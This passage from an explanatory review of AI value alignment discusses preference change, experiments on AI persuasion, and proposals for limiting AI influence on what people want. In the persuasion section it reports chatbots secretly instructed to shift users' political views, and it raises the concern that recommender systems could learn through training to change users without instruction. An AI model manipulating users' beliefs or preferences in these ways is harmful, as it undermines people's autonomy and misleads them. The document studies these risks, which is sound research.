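The numbers in Bob's example would also fit a boy who hates piano lessons at first but loves them once he can play. Many people would approve of giving the boy lessons but disapprove of converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal model may not contain enough information to identify the right objective. They hope AI systems can still make acceptable compromises, since people help one another without a theory of which self's preferences should count.

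The comparison with inaction also requires knowing how someone's preferences would have developed without the system. This may be hard to estimate for someone who has used a video feed since childhood. The model also cannot directly represent meta-preferences, such as Bob's wish not to become someone who enjoys conspiracy theories.

### How far AI systems move opinions

The best evidence that AI systems can change people's minds comes from experiments in which researchers instructed them to do so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in rating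 with those after a chat about a non-political subject.

AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points in the first two experiments. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. After they practised against the AI that had beaten them, their score rose only to 9.7, and that improvement could have been chance.

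The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI system's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

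In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) similarly found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

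Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes may also give it few chances to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some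 of these had one openly persuasive conversation after eight weeks.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects would have shifted the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

The secret version mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned. Even among those who saw its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Its users also rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

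The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference between the two methods, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. They also warn that a determined company could do more than they did, for instance by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. Carroll and colleagues raise a different concern, that a recommender system could learn to change its users without anyone instructing it to. Training could reinforce any influence that raises the reward, including kinds no researcher has thought to test.

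### Changed beliefs and changed values

People can change their opinions without changing their values. A woman who opposes a basic income because she expects people to stop working may support it if a chatbot convinces her that they would not. A man who opposes it because he thinks people should earn what they receive would have to give up that principle to support it.

The persuasion experiments mostly measured support for policies, which depends on both beliefs and values. Checkable claims were important in Hackenburg and colleagues' results, which suggests that much of the persuasion came from changing beliefs. One of the three questions that Velez and colleagues combined asked whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. That question comes closer to measuring a value, but people's answers could still depend on what they think such a guarantee would do. Neither study therefore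 shows that an AI system changed what anyone ultimately cares about.

An AI system might also weaken people's convictions without replacing them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The chatbot reduced participants' confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could increase that confidence. People who are less sure of their views may be easier to sway later.

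If Bob's values haven't changed, and he still wants the truth but has come to believe that the conspiracy theorists tell it, his approval rests on a mistaken belief. Accounts that define V by what an informed person would want can discount that approval. They help less with Derek, who need not be wrong about anything. He knows that poetry may not make him happy and wants to write it anyway, while his later self has learned what a poet's life is like and wants to stop.

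### What alignment papers assume

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see how they used the term "values". Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described the term, and 82% used preferences in its place. Utility maximisation featured in 87%, 53% treated values as static, and 91% did not specify whose values were at issue.

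The sample leans towards papers that use reward functions. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, three of them about reinforcement learning from human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations and kept 94 that dealt seriously with values. The researchers acknowledge that the 87% figure is unsurprising, since reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises a learned reward. Some papers were also hard to classify. Pairs of readers agreed 84% of the time on whether a paper used utility maximisation, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static.

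Engineers can use a utility function without believing that people have a single V. A route planner can trade minutes against tolls with a simple formula, because drivers are willing to make that trade and the route is unlikely to change what they want from life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the preference-based approach but still accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also think simple models may be adequate for systems whose influence is small and brief.

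Defenders of utility functions can also extend them. If Alice likes fast food only on Fridays, the outcome can include the day. If she wants it no more than once a week, the function can score whole weeks instead of single meals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention reward functions that depend on past events, and others that assign a range of values where a person's preferences are incomplete.

These extensions let a utility function represent almost any pattern of preferences, but they don't determine which function to use when the system can change the person. Real-time, initial and final reward are all utility functions over whole histories, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding θ to the description of the world does not resolve this conflict.

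### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow an agreed ideal of what a good assistant does. Different systems would follow different standards, so nobody would have to combine all of humanity's preferences into one function.

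In Alice's case, such a standard might let users bind themselves in advance but cancel after a day's delay. The assistant could follow this rule without knowing which of Alice's conflicting preferences are her true ones. People who disagree about food, health and freedom might all accept the rule.

Somebody would still have to decide who is a stakeholder, what to do if stakeholders cannot agree, and which role a system has when it acts as tutor, friend and shop assistant in the same conversation. Kazeev and Phan's objection that negotiators might endorse bad standards also applies. If people consult AI systems before negotiating, the systems may influence the standards meant to govern them.

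### Richer descriptions of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), argues that companies and governments, as well as AI systems, need to be aligned. A user may want meaningful connection, which a platform measures as daily active users and investors see as quarterly revenue. Each step loses information about what the user cared about. A preference ranking does not help, because it records compulsive scrolling and time with a friend in the same way.

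Edelman and colleagues also doubt that written principles are enough. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions. The researchers call for "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values. These models would constrain what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold, much as a grammar constrains the form of sentences but not their content.

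One early example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. In one exercise, a language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, asking what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" moved on to whether the girl could consult mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the method combined these judgements into a graph to find the values people considered wisest. In a representative sample, 89% of participants found the process and its result fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

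Agreement about fairness does not show that participants cared about the winning values before the interview. Reflection may have revealed their values, or the interviewer's questions may have helped create them, as in the experiments on framing. Edelman and colleagues list how to distinguish real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question, and say that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical. Researchers would also have to choose among several theories of what makes something a value, and different theories may give different results.

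### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will shape preferences and try to set limits on how they do it. Their model separates a person's preferences from their beliefs, which Carroll and colleagues had combined in θ. It divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through goals and personal commitments to abstract values. The system may pursue its estimate of the person's well-being only within five limits:

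- **Inner coherence.** It should not create too much conflict between the layers, for instance by feeding a craving at the expense of a commitment.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should not look back and strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** Preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a chosen baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not increase factual errors that affect what the person wants.
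- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Bob's case shows why it helps to have several limits. Reflective endorsement alone would not protect him, because once converted he would endorse what had happened. But the system would have broken the fourth limit by making his beliefs less accurate, and it might have broken the third by changing his preferences too much.

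Derek is harder to help. If he becomes a poet, he will regret it, but otherwise he will still have his ambition and regret not becoming one. A strict version of reflective endorsement would rule out both outcomes, so somebody would have to decide how much regret to tolerate and whose regret matters more.

Kanwal and Tran do not specify such tolerances or the baseline for measuring influence. For a video feed, the baseline might be as little intervention as possible, but for a teaching system it might be a human tutor, who also changes what pupils care about. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline suits efforts to prevent manipulation but not cases such as addiction, where leaving preferences alone may do harm.

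The model also retains something much like V. Kanwal and Tran use R* for a person's "true experienced well-being" over a whole course of events, including both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. They assume that nobody can observe R* directly and that a system must estimate it. But R*, like V, has no single value to estimate unless something determines how much Derek's achievement as a poet should count against his unhappiness.
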